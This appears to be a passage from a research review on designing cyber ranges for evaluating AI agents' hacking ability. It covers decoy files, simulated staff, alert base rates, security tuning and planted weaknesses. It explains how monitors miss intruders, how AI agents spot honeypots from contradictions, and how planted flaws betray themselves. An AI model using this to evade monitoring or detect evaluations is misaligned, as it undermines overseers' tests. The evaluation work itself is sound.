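Random words can't provide any of this, so the builder needs meaningful text, and enough of it. If the wiki has three pages and one is about backups, that page is nearly as conspicuous as the lone file on the empty server.

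### Passwords and keys

Credential artifacts are found wherever someone needed a password and had no better place to keep it. Common places are nightly scripts, configuration files, shared spreadsheets, old mail and chat messages, passwords saved in browsers, and the memory of machines where someone is still signed in.

Secrets are easiest to count in code, because outsiders can search public repositories. In 2019, Michael Meli and two colleagues reported that they had scanned new public code on GitHub for nearly six months, and a snapshot of older projects. They found keys and other secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new secrets appearing every day.

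Private code seems to be no better. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, reported in 2025 that 35% of the private repositories it had scanned contained at least one. It also reported that 70% of the secrets it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. The company benefits if the problem looks serious, and its customers may not be typical, but its figures suggest that about a third of the repositories on a range's code server should contain a secret, and that some of the older secrets should no longer work.

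These counts don't cover laptops, shared folders or mailboxes, so a builder has to estimate how many passwords to leave there. Varying the number between ranges seems sensible. What each password opens also matters. Most real passwords open very little, whereas the file in the Equifax replica unlocks every database.

### Public collections, generated text and real data

Public document collections are useful because real people wrote the documents for real purposes. The Enron collection, which became public after an American regulator investigated the company, has about half a million emails from around 150 employees, mostly senior managers. The emails have believable dates, and the people writing them misunderstand and forget things.

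But these emails come from an energy company around 2001 and would be out of place in a surveyors' office. The training data of AI models almost certainly includes them, so an agent might recognise them. Another collection, Govdocs1, has about a million files from American government websites. These are finished documents that an agency chose to publish, so they include few rough drafts and presumably few passwords.

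Agrawal and colleagues decided against collecting copies of whole disks. A disk has too many properties for a collection to cover, experimenters could not change one property at a time, and the copies would be too expensive to store and share.

Language models can write documents on request. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tested several models on decoy credentials and files, using prompts developed on GPT-3.5. Some of the results looked realistic, while others looked realistic only at first glance and had mistakes or signs of machine writing. Current models are far better, and errors within a single document are probably no longer the main problem.

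Repetition is harder to remove. If a builder sends the same request 500 times, changing only the topic, the replies will tend to have similar openings, lengths and tone, and the same few invented surnames will keep appearing. Memos from twelve surveyors will then read as if one person wrote them. Builders can reduce repetition by giving each author a distinct writing style and by including short, careless and unfinished messages. They can also measure it, for example by counting how many documents share a run of eight words and comparing that with the count for a real mailbox.

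Documents also contain charts and tables. Nguyen, Liebowitz and Nepal (2024) point out in *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* that those in a decoy have to agree with the surrounding text and with the real documents the decoy imitates. The image generators they discuss tended to produce unreadable labels and unconvincing data, so the researchers trained two models of their own to produce charts.

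A range could also generate each file only when someone opens it, which avoids generating files that nobody reads. *LLMHoney* (2025), a paper on an imitation server whose replies come from a language model, suggests this because the server has only a few files. For an evaluation, it would be better to generate all the files in advance and save them. Otherwise two agents could find different files on the same machine, which would make their results harder to compare.

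The remaining method is to copy real files and disguise them. In *Design and Analysis of Decoy Systems for Computer Security*, Bowen (2011) did this on machines meant to attract intruders. He filled the home folders of three invented users with 50 to 100 files from real personal accounts, changed the names in them, and added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". He then posted the machines' addresses and passwords on web forums. About 20 people signed in during the first week, and nearly all of them opened a decoy among their first few files.

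The result suggests that a few dozen real files don't hide a document with an obvious name. Bowen did not try less obvious names, so the result doesn't show how long the visitors would have needed to find a password in a file called "notes3".

Disguising real data is laborious. A person's name may appear in the text, in the file's properties, in a scanned signature and in other people's mail, and the builder has to replace it with the same substitute everywhere. Removing everything confidential may also remove what an intruder would look for. Training a language model on the real files doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model can reproduce sensitive passages, a risk that *Deception for Cyber Defence* also mentions.

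### Making documents on different machines agree

In a real company, a document on one machine often describes another machine correctly. Ghanem finds this kind of coherence lacking in ranges that software assembles from a stock of parts. Each part may work on its own, but the software has no description of the company to explain why a document exists, who wrote it and what else that person would have known.

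Checking documents against one another quickly becomes impractical, because a thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, any of which could contain a contradiction. If the builder keeps a single list of dated facts about the company, each document needs only one check against that list. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* describes a generator of fictional companies that does something similar for business records.

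Such a list also has to limit what each author knows. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes software that simulates staff in military exercises. The software gives each simulated person a "knowledge horizon", which is what that person knows and could realistically know at a given moment. The horizon grows as events happen and colleagues talk. Before the exercise begins, the designers also write reference documents about the places, people and groups in its story. If the same limits applied to documents, a surveyor's email would not mention a firewall rule that only Dilip has seen.

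If the surveyors moved their backups to a new server in March, a wiki page from January should name the old server and a ticket from April should name the new one. An agent can use the dates to explain the contradiction. But if two documents from the same week give different addresses for the same server, and no typing error or move explains it, the builder has probably made a mistake.

Models released since Ghanem's talk in February 2025 can probably work from a description of a whole small network and write documents that fit it. The builder would still have to update the documents whenever the network changes, and software that produces hundreds of variants of a range has to do this for every variant.

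### Testing whether content is believable

Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), proposed a formal test of a decoy's believability. A judge receives one real document and one decoy and has to pick the real one from their contents alone. The decoy is perfect if the judge is right only half the time, as if guessing. They distinguish believability from enticingness, which is how much an intruder wants to open a document, and conspicuousness, which is how easy it is to find. Bowen's "stolen passwords" file was conspicuous and enticing, but its name alone might make a careful intruder suspicious. Ben Salem and Stolfo, in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), ran two user studies on the trade-offs between such properties.

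A test that shows judges pairs of documents can't detect contradictions between a document and the rest of the network. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues expect a moderately skilled intruder to check a document against outside evidence, for example by looking up the person it names. For a range, it would be better to show judges a whole folder or machine.

Bowen later ran a similar test with people, using network traffic instead of documents. He recorded the traffic of five computers, generated imitations of it, and asked judges to label each of the ten as real or decoy. Fifteen judges, most of them experts in network security, were right 49% of the time, and 19 students who spent longer on the task were right 55% of the time. Neither result differs significantly from guessing. But if the students' 190 answers were independent, their true rate could be from about 48% to 62%.

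The average also does not show the most useful finding, that four of the students found real flaws, such as network hardware from obscure manufacturers and a wrong setting in the traffic. An AI agent that notices one such flaw could use it to recognise every generated document in a range, so a builder should read the judges' reasons as well as their scores.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on language models and honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders), reports that *Beekeeper* (Ilg, Germek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to analyse how realistic honeypots are. Attempts to download and use files often gave the honeypots away, so it would be sensible to test whether files in a range open and run, as well as whether they read well.

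The most careful recent test is *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026), in which AI agents attacked imitations of 16 web applications and could stop if they suspected a honeypot. A language model wrote every reply the imitations sent. On average, the agents identified the imitations 24% of the time. The same agents also attacked real versions of the applications, to measure false alarms. One agent, Gemini CLI, flagged more imitations than the others did, but it flagged real applications about as often as imitations, so its flags did little to distinguish the two.

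A test of documents needs the same control. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the generated folders and 55% of the real ones as fake. Its accuracy on an equal mix is (60% + 45%)/2, or 52.5%, which is barely better than guessing. Without the result for real folders, the 60% would look like a serious failure of the generated ones.

*Honeyval* also has some evidence that contradictions matter. The agents often cited replies that conflicted with earlier ones as their reason for suspicion. In one variant, the imitation left out the conversation history whenever a separate model judged it unnecessary. Gemini CLI's detection rate rose from 38% to 66% when one model generated the imitation's replies and from 50% to 82% when another did. Slower replies could explain part of the first increase, but the model in the second case answered in under a second either way. The variant also made more plain errors,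 so contradictions may not be the only cause.

These were web applications, and an agent reading files can't query them as it can query a server. The agents also knew they might be facing a honeypot, which probably made them more suspicious.

Believability tests measure realism, so a range could pass them with only a tenth as many files as a real office. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the range with a baseline, like the one Agrawal and colleagues made for file sizes and folders. No similar baseline seems to exist for the share of wiki pages that are out of date or the number of old passwords in a mailbox.

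## Do user activity and security monitoring behave as they would in a working network?

Usually they don't. Most ranges have too little ordinary user activity, and the simulated staff who produce it tend to behave too regularly and too much alike. Many ranges also have no security monitoring, or monitoring that nobody has adjusted to the network. The two problems are connected because ordinary activity helps to hide an intruder from the monitoring.

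### Four kinds of data generator

Hwang and Bush compare four ways of producing artificial activity. Dynamism here means how well a generator can respond to events during an exercise.

| Generator | What it does | Realism | Dynamism | Complexity | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Gives a fixed response | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fuzzer | Sends many random inputs in a valid format | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
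| Simulator | Models how users or systems behave | High | High | High | Low |
| Replayer | Plays back recorded data | High | Low | Low | High |

A fuzzer might send a web server thousands of requests that follow web protocols but contain nonsense. This is a good way to find programming errors, but Hwang and Bush consider it unsuitable for training because it doesn't imitate real use. It would be just as unsuitable for hiding an intruder, since a monitoring system could easily separate the nonsense from other traffic.

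A traffic replayer uses real data but covers only the situations that someone recorded. It also doesn't reproduce what users did on their computers to generate the traffic. An intruder who took over Ana's laptop on the surveyors' range would find no trace of the emails that the recorded traffic shows her sending.

Simulators can imitate a network protocol, a whole system or a user. A program that imitates only the protocol can produce web requests with little computing power, while one that imitates the user has to open a browser and click on links.

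### Simulated staff

GHOSTS, the software from Updyke and colleagues, imitates the user. It controls the browser installed on the machine, so a visit to a website should leave much the same traces as a person's visit. Its simulated staff can also run commands, exchange emails, write office documents and sit idle. However, GHOSTS runs on the simulated user's own machine, so an intruder who lists the running programs might find it. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) describes controlling each workstation from outside, with a mixture of fixed rules and deep learning, which should leave less for an intruder to find.

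Updyke and colleagues used the GHOSTS software to simulate more than 100 people in three two-week military exercises. It carried out about 1.65 million operations in 34,579 hours of simulated presence, or about 48 per person per hour. The researchers reduced the activity after the first week, partly because of feedback from participants and observers.

Participants rated the realism highly, and those who rated it higher also tended to rate the training value higher. But only 22 of the 62 participants answered the survey, and people who enjoyed an exercise may well rate everything about it highly. The researchers also did not compare the activity with logs from a real network, so although the reduction after the first week made the range more believable to its users, the study does not show whether it made the range more like a real office.

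Builders often schedule simulated user activity in advance. In *ACTING* (2026), which describes a platform for linking ranges, designers specify the number of simulated users, their roles, and each action and its time, although trainers can change these during the exercise. Taking the settings from data is better founded. *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) does this for web browsing, using published statistics on how people browse.

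Language models can now take over some of the planning. SEI, the Carnegie Mellon institute that built GHOSTS, offers Ranger, a tool that uses generative AI to direct the simulated staff. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 20-person organisation in which each employee is an AI agent with a role, a personality and a memory of previous days. The agents plan their work, hold meetings and email one another, and some attack the organisation from inside. Yu and colleagues simulated a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, and recorded sign-ins, emails, browsing, file use, network traffic and system calls.

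### Comparing simulated staff with real logs

In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) tested simulated staff against real traffic. They recorded connections on a university network over three academic terms and had experts label each device as one that people use, such as a laptop, or one that runs by itself, such as a printer or thermostat. For each term, they trained a classifier to identify which kind a device was from a day's connections. All three classifiers were right more than 90% of the time.

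Lamp and colleagues then used the classifiers to score a widely used user-simulation program from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. A score above 0.5 means the traffic looks human. With its default settings, the program averaged between 0.24 and 0.31, partly because it exchanged very little data when real people were busy. When the researchers made each simulated user stop for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if for a meeting or a break, the scores rose on all three classifiers.

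The program's behaviour may not fully explain its low scores. It ran on 14 virtual machines with a server version of Linux, and the devices labelled as non-human included servers and virtual machines, so the classifiers may have responded to the type of machine as well as the behaviour. Having real people work on the same virtual machines for a few days would have separated the two effects.

A program can also match the average employee's behavior without reproducing the differences between employees. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared its simulated users with sign-ins at Los Alamos and with CERT, a widely used set of artificial office logs. The simulated users matched CERT closely on the number of machines each person used in a day, and fairly well on the daily rhythm of web requests. But activity was spread much more evenly among them. Their Gini coefficient,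 which is 0 if everyone is equally active and approaches 1 if one person does nearly everything, was 0.05, against 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data.

A population in which everyone makes between 85 and 115 requests a day, spread evenly over that range, has a Gini coefficient of 0.05. If activity follows an exponential distribution, the coefficient is 0.5 and the busiest tenth of people make about a third of the requests. A monitoring rule that flags anyone who makes more than twice the average number of requests would flag none of the first population and about 14% of the second. An intruder who used an account heavily would stand out in the first network but could pass for a busy employee in the second.

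*Chimera* has weaker evidence of realism. Human judges rated its logs about as realistic as those from a five-day contest between teams of students, who may not have behaved like employees. Yu and colleagues also found that programs for detecting insider attacks did worse on their data than on CERT, with an average F1 score (which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.83 instead of 0.99. This suggests that attacks are harder to detect in their data, but random noise would have the same effect.

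Attacks are also far too common in these logs. They account for about 5 billion of the 25 billion entries, and this proportion has a large effect on how good a detector looks.

### How ordinary activity hides an intruder

Suppose a detector on the surveyors' network catches 80% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones. An event here is one log record, such as a sign-in or the opening of a file. On a day with 20 malicious events and a million benign ones, the detector correctly flags 16 events and wrongly flags 1,000, so only 1.6% of its 1,016 alerts are real.

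If there are M malicious and B benign events, and the detector flags a share d of the malicious ones and a share f of the benign ones, the share of alerts that are real is

M × d / (M × d + B × f)

The 20 malicious events and the detector stay the same throughout the table, and only the amount of ordinary activity changes. In the last column, the administrator, Dilip, has time to read 20 alerts a day and picks them at random.

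| Benign events | False alerts | All alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Chance that Dilip reads at least one real alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17 | 94% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 26 | 62% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 116 | 14% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,016 | 1.6% | 27% |

The detector is equally good in every row, so a range with little background activity makes the defender look more effective than they would be in a working office. It also makes an attacking agent look easier to catch.

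In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. He showed that catching more of the malicious records would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. A detector that caught all 20 but also flagged one benign record in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alerts, and only 2% of its alerts would be real. To make two thirds of them real, it would have to flag only one benign record in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that real systems could do this and still catch most attacks.

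Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the warning still holds and that people remain unclear about what counts as a low false alarm rate. Part of the confusion may be that the term has two meanings. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, apparently meaning the share of alerts that are false. Axelsson uses the term for the share of benign events that raise an alert. On the busy day in the table, 98.4% of alerts are false, while 0.1% of benign events raise an alert.

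Figures from a real security team are worse than Axelsson's example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, correct matches with an innocent explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the centre must keep for an old system.

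More activity alone won't reproduce these benign triggers. The backup account at the surveyors' office reads every file each night, as a thief would. A range whose simulated staff only browse the web and write memos could produce a million events a day and almost no alerts. It also needs the backups, odd administrator scripts and old software that set off alerts in real organisations.

Yang and colleagues also found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in that period, so detecting all eleven would have required other kinds of monitoring, not just more alerts. The figures come from one site with an unusually open network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so a small office would have a different mix of alerts.

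A quiet range, with few false alerts, can still be useful for training. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people learned to judge simulated alerts. One group practised on a set in which 52% of the alerts were real, and the other on a set in which 12% were. When both groups then faced a set with 32% real alerts, the first group found more of the attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Beginners may need to see plenty of attacks to learn what they look like. But their scores on such a range would be weak evidence of how they'd cope with 1,000 false alerts a day.

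### Levels of defence

Ranges described as "defended" can differ greatly, and the conclusions an evaluator can draw from an agent's successful attack depend on which defences the range has.

| Defence | What happens when the agent is careless | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The agent can complete the attack if nobody resists |
| Blocking software | Some of its actions fail | It can get past these controls at these settings |
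| Logging without response | It leaves evidence and carries on | The same as with no defence, plus which steps left evidence |
| Scored alerts | It loses points or the run ends | It can succeed with only so many alerts under these rules |
| People or agents who respond | It may lose accounts, machines or access | It can beat these defenders |

AISI's early ranges had no defences, so it limited its conclusions to weakly defended networks. A range with blocking software supports a stronger claim, although the agent can still keep trying without its failed attempts getting it caught.

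Logging an attack without responding to it takes little effort and doesn't disrupt the attack. The evaluator can also apply new detection rules to the saved logs later. But an agent that nobody has told to be discreet has no reason to hide, so a long trail of evidence doesn't show that it is unable to hide. The logs also don't show what the agent would have done if someone had disabled its account halfway through.

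Scored alerts give the agent a reason to be careful if its instructions mention them. The simplest rule is to end the run at the first alert. This assumes a defender who reads every alert and never dismisses a real one. Dilip, on his busy day, has only a 27% chance of reading even one of the 16 real alerts. An evaluator could instead end the run with a probability that depends on how many alerts a real team would receive and read. That would be more faithful but would add randomness to results that already vary from run to run.

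A cyber range comes closest to the defences of a well-run company when it includes responders. These can be people or AI defenders that change the network while the attacker works, like those of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. AI defenders also make repeated runs easier to compare, because they can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. But the range still needs ordinary activity, because a defender that sees only attacks can score perfectly by treating every alert as an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) avoids this problem with ALERT-BENCH, a test in which AI agents have to dismiss or escalate alerts from both attacks and benign activity.

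Commercial products can blur these categories. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested AI agents that choose the settings of Microsoft's endpoint protection. Prinos and Brush installed the product on an eight-machine version of the GOAD practice lab and attacked the lab with an automated penetration tester from their employer, Horizon3.ai. The product also has an automatic response system, which in early trials locked accounts and isolated machines until several attacks in a row produced almost no results. In five of the eight later trials, the rules the agents chose accounted for less than 2% of the blocked actions, and the automatic system accounted for the rest.

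### Why the product's name is not enough

Naming the security product isn't enough to describe a range's defence, because the same product can be configured strictly or loosely. Prinos and Brush count more than 100 basic settings in Microsoft's product. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be more than 10^30 combinations. Many rules can either block an action or only record it, so the same product can block actions in one range and only log them in another.

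A stricter setting doesn't always make an intruder easier to catch. With the detector in the table, Dilip gets 1,016 alerts on the busy day and will probably miss all 16 real ones. If he loosens the settings so that the detector catches only 5 of the 20 malicious events and wrongly flags 15 of the million benign ones, he gets 20 alerts, reads them all and sees the five real ones. This setting is better for him, although it would look worse in a test that counted only the malicious events caught.

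Security teams must decide how general to make each detection rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which are meant to catch more attacks, create significantly more work for analysts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes measuring the effect of such choices by injecting artificial attacks into a monitored network and comparing analysts' reports under two configurations, one of which produces fewer irrelevant alerts.

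Companies also tune their security products gradually. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends that customers let each rule record without blocking for 30 days, then add exceptions for the company's own programs, and only then turn on blocking. A range builder can turn on blocking for every rule on the first day, because there are no staff whose work would be interrupted. The resulting defence may be stricter than most real companies could tolerate. Ordinary user activity is therefore useful even in a test of blocking software, because it shows what legitimate work a strict setting would disrupt.

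The lack of staff also limits which protections a range can include. Prinos and Brush left out the filters that block dangerous websites because nobody in their lab was browsing the web.

Exceptions tend to stay once added. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many monitoring products can use. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Most exceptions based on a program's name or location would also exempt a program controlled by an intruder without special privileges. A range builder who downloads the rules today gets these public exceptions, but none that a particular company has added for its own software. A range with freshly installed rules is therefore likely to have fewer blind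 spots than a company that has used them for years, and more false alerts if it reproduces the company's ordinary activity.

A security product's behaviour can change between runs even when its settings stay the same. In one test, Prinos and Brush recorded 111 blocks by the automatic system. Two days later, with the same settings, they recorded 991. Alerts left over from earlier attacks seem to have been part of the reason, because the starting counts were much lower, at 2 and 71, after the researchers began clearing those alerts between runs. If an evaluator ran an agent ten times against such a product without resetting it, the product would be more likely to block the tenth attempt than the first.

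Alert counts also need checking. One rule, meant to stop intruders from stealing passwords from a computer's memory, fired 55 times while the penetration tester made 370 such attempts. Most or all of the 55 alerts came from ordinary Windows processes, so the 15% ratio of alerts to attempts is not a detection rate, and the rule may not have caught the attacker at all. The product also reports repeated events from the same process only once an hour, which could hide some real detections.

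An evaluator describing a range's defence should report which security rules are on, whether they block activity or only record it, what exceptions they have, and who reads the alerts. It would also help to run the range for a day without an attack and publish the number of alerts. If a 20-machine office produces none, either its rules are very loose or its simulated staff do too little to trigger them.

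## Should the weaknesses in a range be planted or left to occur naturally?

Most evaluators probably need both planted and naturally occurring weaknesses. Planted weaknesses make it easier to score agents and interpret their failures, while naturally occurring ones give better evidence of how an agent would do against a real organisation. A range with a planted route always has a way in, which many real networks may not have.

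### Cases in between

The backup account's password in the surveyors' range is a planted weakness. It would be naturally occurring if Dilip, the administrator, had saved the password on the file server while testing the nightly backup and then forgotten it. The two files could be identical, but only Dilip's would be evidence of what happens in real offices.

Many weaknesses fall between these two.

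| Origin | Example at the surveyors' office | What the builders choose |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | A password in a text file | The flaw, its place and how hard it is to find |
| Reintroduced | An old programming mistake put back into the current mail server | Which flaw, and on which machine |
| Old release | A mail server that is two years out of date | Which release, and on which machine |
| Random process | Simulated administrators who sometimes grant too many rights | How often mistakes happen |
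| Natural | A firewall rule that Dilip got wrong | Nothing |

An old software release has genuine flaws that its programmers made by accident, but someone chose to install that release. *RangeFactory* uses software of this kind. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes a benchmark for bug-finding tools that reintroduces real past vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs. *AgentCyberRange* mixes undisclosed, public and synthetic flaws.

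A weakness that nobody planned can still be unrepresentative of those in real networks. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy was an unplanned mistake by people building a test network over a few months. Real companies make mistakes over years of ordinary administration, so theirs may be of different kinds.

### The case for planting

If an agent fails on a network where nobody knows of an attack route, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was weak or the network was secure. Planting weaknesses removes this doubt because the builders can check that the route works by following it themselves before the test.

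Researchers who test bug-finding software faced the same problem. In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues point out that measuring how many flaws a tool misses requires knowing how many there are. Collecting real flaws is slow, and an earlier team needed about six months to document 14. The LAVA program could insert a flaw into a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds, and each flaw came with an input that triggered it.

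A known route also allows automatic scoring. AISI wrote the 32 steps of The Last Ones, which is the only reason it can count how many an agent completes.

Builders can also control the difficulty of planted weaknesses. In one LAVA experiment, each flaw was triggered either by a single value out of about four billion or by any value in a range. A fuzzer with five hours to crash the program on each flaw found none of the 12 that needed a single value, and 11 of the 14 that could be triggered by about two million values. On a network, a builder can similarly raise the difficulty by lengthening the route or hiding a password among more files.

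### What a score on planted routes leaves out

Planted weaknesses reflect what the builders thought of and knew how to test. Builders also choose how many to include, so the density of weaknesses in a range isn't evidence of their density elsewhere. An agent that knows a solution exists has a reason to keep searching that a real intruder may not have.

Ranges with planted weaknesses always have a solvable route, so an agent's success rate in them can be much higher than in real networks. If an agent succeeds in 60% of networks that have a route, and only a quarter of real networks have one, its success rate across real networks is 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%.

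More generally, let r be the share of real networks that have a route like the planted ones, p the agent's success rate on those networks, and u its success rate on the others. The overall rate is

r × p + (1 − r) × u

| Assumption | r | p | u | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 25% | 60% | 0% | 15% |
| Natural routes are harder than planted ones | 25% | 30% | 0% | 7.5% |
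| The agent sometimes finds routes of other kinds | 25% | 60% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Most networks have a route | 70% | 60% | 0% | 42% |

The 15% figure therefore depends on the assumptions that natural routes are as hard as planted ones and that the agent never succeeds without such a route. It also depends on the real networks having defences similar to the range's, and on the agent having the same starting point and budget.

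The quarter is only an illustration, and the true share could be very different. In the directory studies described earlier, the share of users with a route to the highest privileges ranged from about 0.02% at one university to about 70% in a survey of other networks. An agent that starts on a random user's account and succeeds on 60% of the available routes would succeed about 0.01% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second.

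The share is hard to measure because a failed search doesn't prove that there is no route. On the university network that Lin and colleagues studied, all ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave them administrator- or system-level access, but that is only one network.

Repeated attempts can't raise the overall success rate above the share of networks with a route. If attempts are independent, three of them would succeed on 94% of the networks that have a route, but on only 23% of all networks. A 15% success rate still leaves an industry as a whole exposed. An attacker who tries 20 companies once each, and would accept any of them as a target, has a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

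### Planted and real flaws in software testing

Software researchers have compared planted flaws with real ones in much more detail than range builders have. Flaws planted with LAVA seemed hard to find at first. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues used it to plant 2,265 in four small programs, and two leading bug-finding tools together found 41 of them, less than 2%.

In slides for the same project, also titled *LAVA*, Leek, Hulin and colleagues (2016) wrote that realism was a concern but "hard to quantify". They suggested measuring it by how much of a program's run the inserted code leaves unchanged before the flaw appears. By this measure, the flaws generally came late in the run, and they added that "if anything we need some easier ones".

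*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that fairly simple techniques could find all of the flaws in this set because the flaws follow a simple pattern. The same pattern appears in a later experiment by Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022). AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted flaws on its own and 655 when given a list of constants copied from the programs, because those constants triggered most of the flaws.

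*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial flaws from three collections with 80 real vulnerabilities. In the LAVA set, 92% of the values that inputs had to match were 32-bit integers, against 17% in the real programs, where about half were single characters. Real programs also tend to process the input before it reaches the flaw, for example by converting text to a number. This happened for 62% of the real vulnerabilities, 40% of the flaws that experts wrote by hand for a competition, and none of the LAVA flaws.

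Geng and colleagues then changed the flaws in one program to resemble real ones in both respects, and AFL found significantly more of them than before.

Bundt and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using 83.5 years of processor time. The fuzzers found thousands of planted flaws but none of about 50 publicly reported real ones in the same software. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had switched off a memory checker needed to reveal most of the real flaws, and 17 of the real flaws were reachable only with command-line options the tests didn't use.

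The location of the flaws is better evidence. In the three programs with known real flaws, 172 of the 204 planted flaws were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In one of those programs, the two real flaws that the tests could have detected were at least two functions further on.

Real flaws may be hard to find partly because people have already removed the easy ones. Bundt and colleagues note that this program had been continuously and automatically tested for years. Networks probably also differ in how many of their easy flaws have been removed. A bank that pays for regular penetration tests may have only obscure weaknesses left, while a neglected office may have weaknesses that are easier to find than anything a range builder would plant.

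Planted flaws can also mislead when the aim is only to compare tools. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Angora, another fuzzer, found almost all of the flaws planted by LAVA and AFL found fewer, but AFL found some real vulnerabilities that Angora missed. Comparisons of AI agents could mislead in a similar way if one model has learned the habits of people who build security exercises.

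DARPA, the US military research agency, used flaws closer to real ones in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. According to *SoK*, a 2026 review of the contest (not the honeypot survey with the same short title), the final had 63 known flaws, most written by hand and modelled on past ones. Plain fuzzing found 34. The organisers had deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find, to test repair instead of discovery.

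Even these flaws had recognisable features. Some were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a security puzzle. In the tasks that asked systems to check a change to a program, the changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A system could have guessed from the length alone whether a change contained a planted flaw, although the review doesn't report that any did.

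Software flaws are an imperfect guide to cyber ranges, where many weaknesses are passwords and permissions, but builders who plant weaknesses in ranges seem likely to make the same kinds of mistake. For example, a password in a folder that every new employee opens is like a software flaw one step from a program's main path. Builders may put it there because they have to reach it too.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

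AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a system with no planted weaknesses. The target was a staging copy of AISI's research platform on Amazon's cloud, which is a separate version used for trying out changes. It had the same defences and monitoring as the working platform, but no real users or data. This makes it an unusually faithful range for a reference population of one system, AISI's own platform.

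The imagined attacker already had a researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. The aim was to gain more privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI used several models and three methods:

- a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code
- an autonomous agent probed the running system with an ordinary researcher's access
- a security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed the most promising leads by hand

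Both methods that worked on the running system found the same hidden weakness, a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without any action by the victims. One model found the chain for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time.

AISI's engineers called the route comprehensible but unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is a good argument for natural weaknesses, since builders can't plant a route they haven't thought of.

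The source code review needed the least preparation but the most human time overall. It produced the most reports rated high or critical. An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice, sometimes because other code already prevented the attack.

During the search, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities.

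The study doesn't give a success rate for each model or say how many attempts failed, so its results can't be compared with scores on AISI's ranges. It also covers only one platform, and organisations are probably more likely to publish a search that finds something than one that doesn't. The study shows that r, in the formula above, isn't zero even for an organisation that specialises in this subject, but it can't show how large r is.

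### Scoring weaknesses that nobody planned

An agent that finds an unknown weakness in a range has done something closer to a real attack than one that follows the builders' route, but an automatic scorer may not count the discovery. In the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange*, the scorer checks that an attack worked and then compares its target address with the answer key. One agent found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The researchers had to confirm such discoveries by hand, and they recommend reporting them separately from the main score.

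Without an answer key, someone has to check every reported vulnerability. On the university network, the researchers and IT staff checked each finding. The ten professionals' reports contained 49 different valid vulnerabilities. Agents made more false claims than most of the professionals. The two versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own AI system, each submitted 11 findings, and 82% of one version's findings were valid, compared with 55% of the other's.

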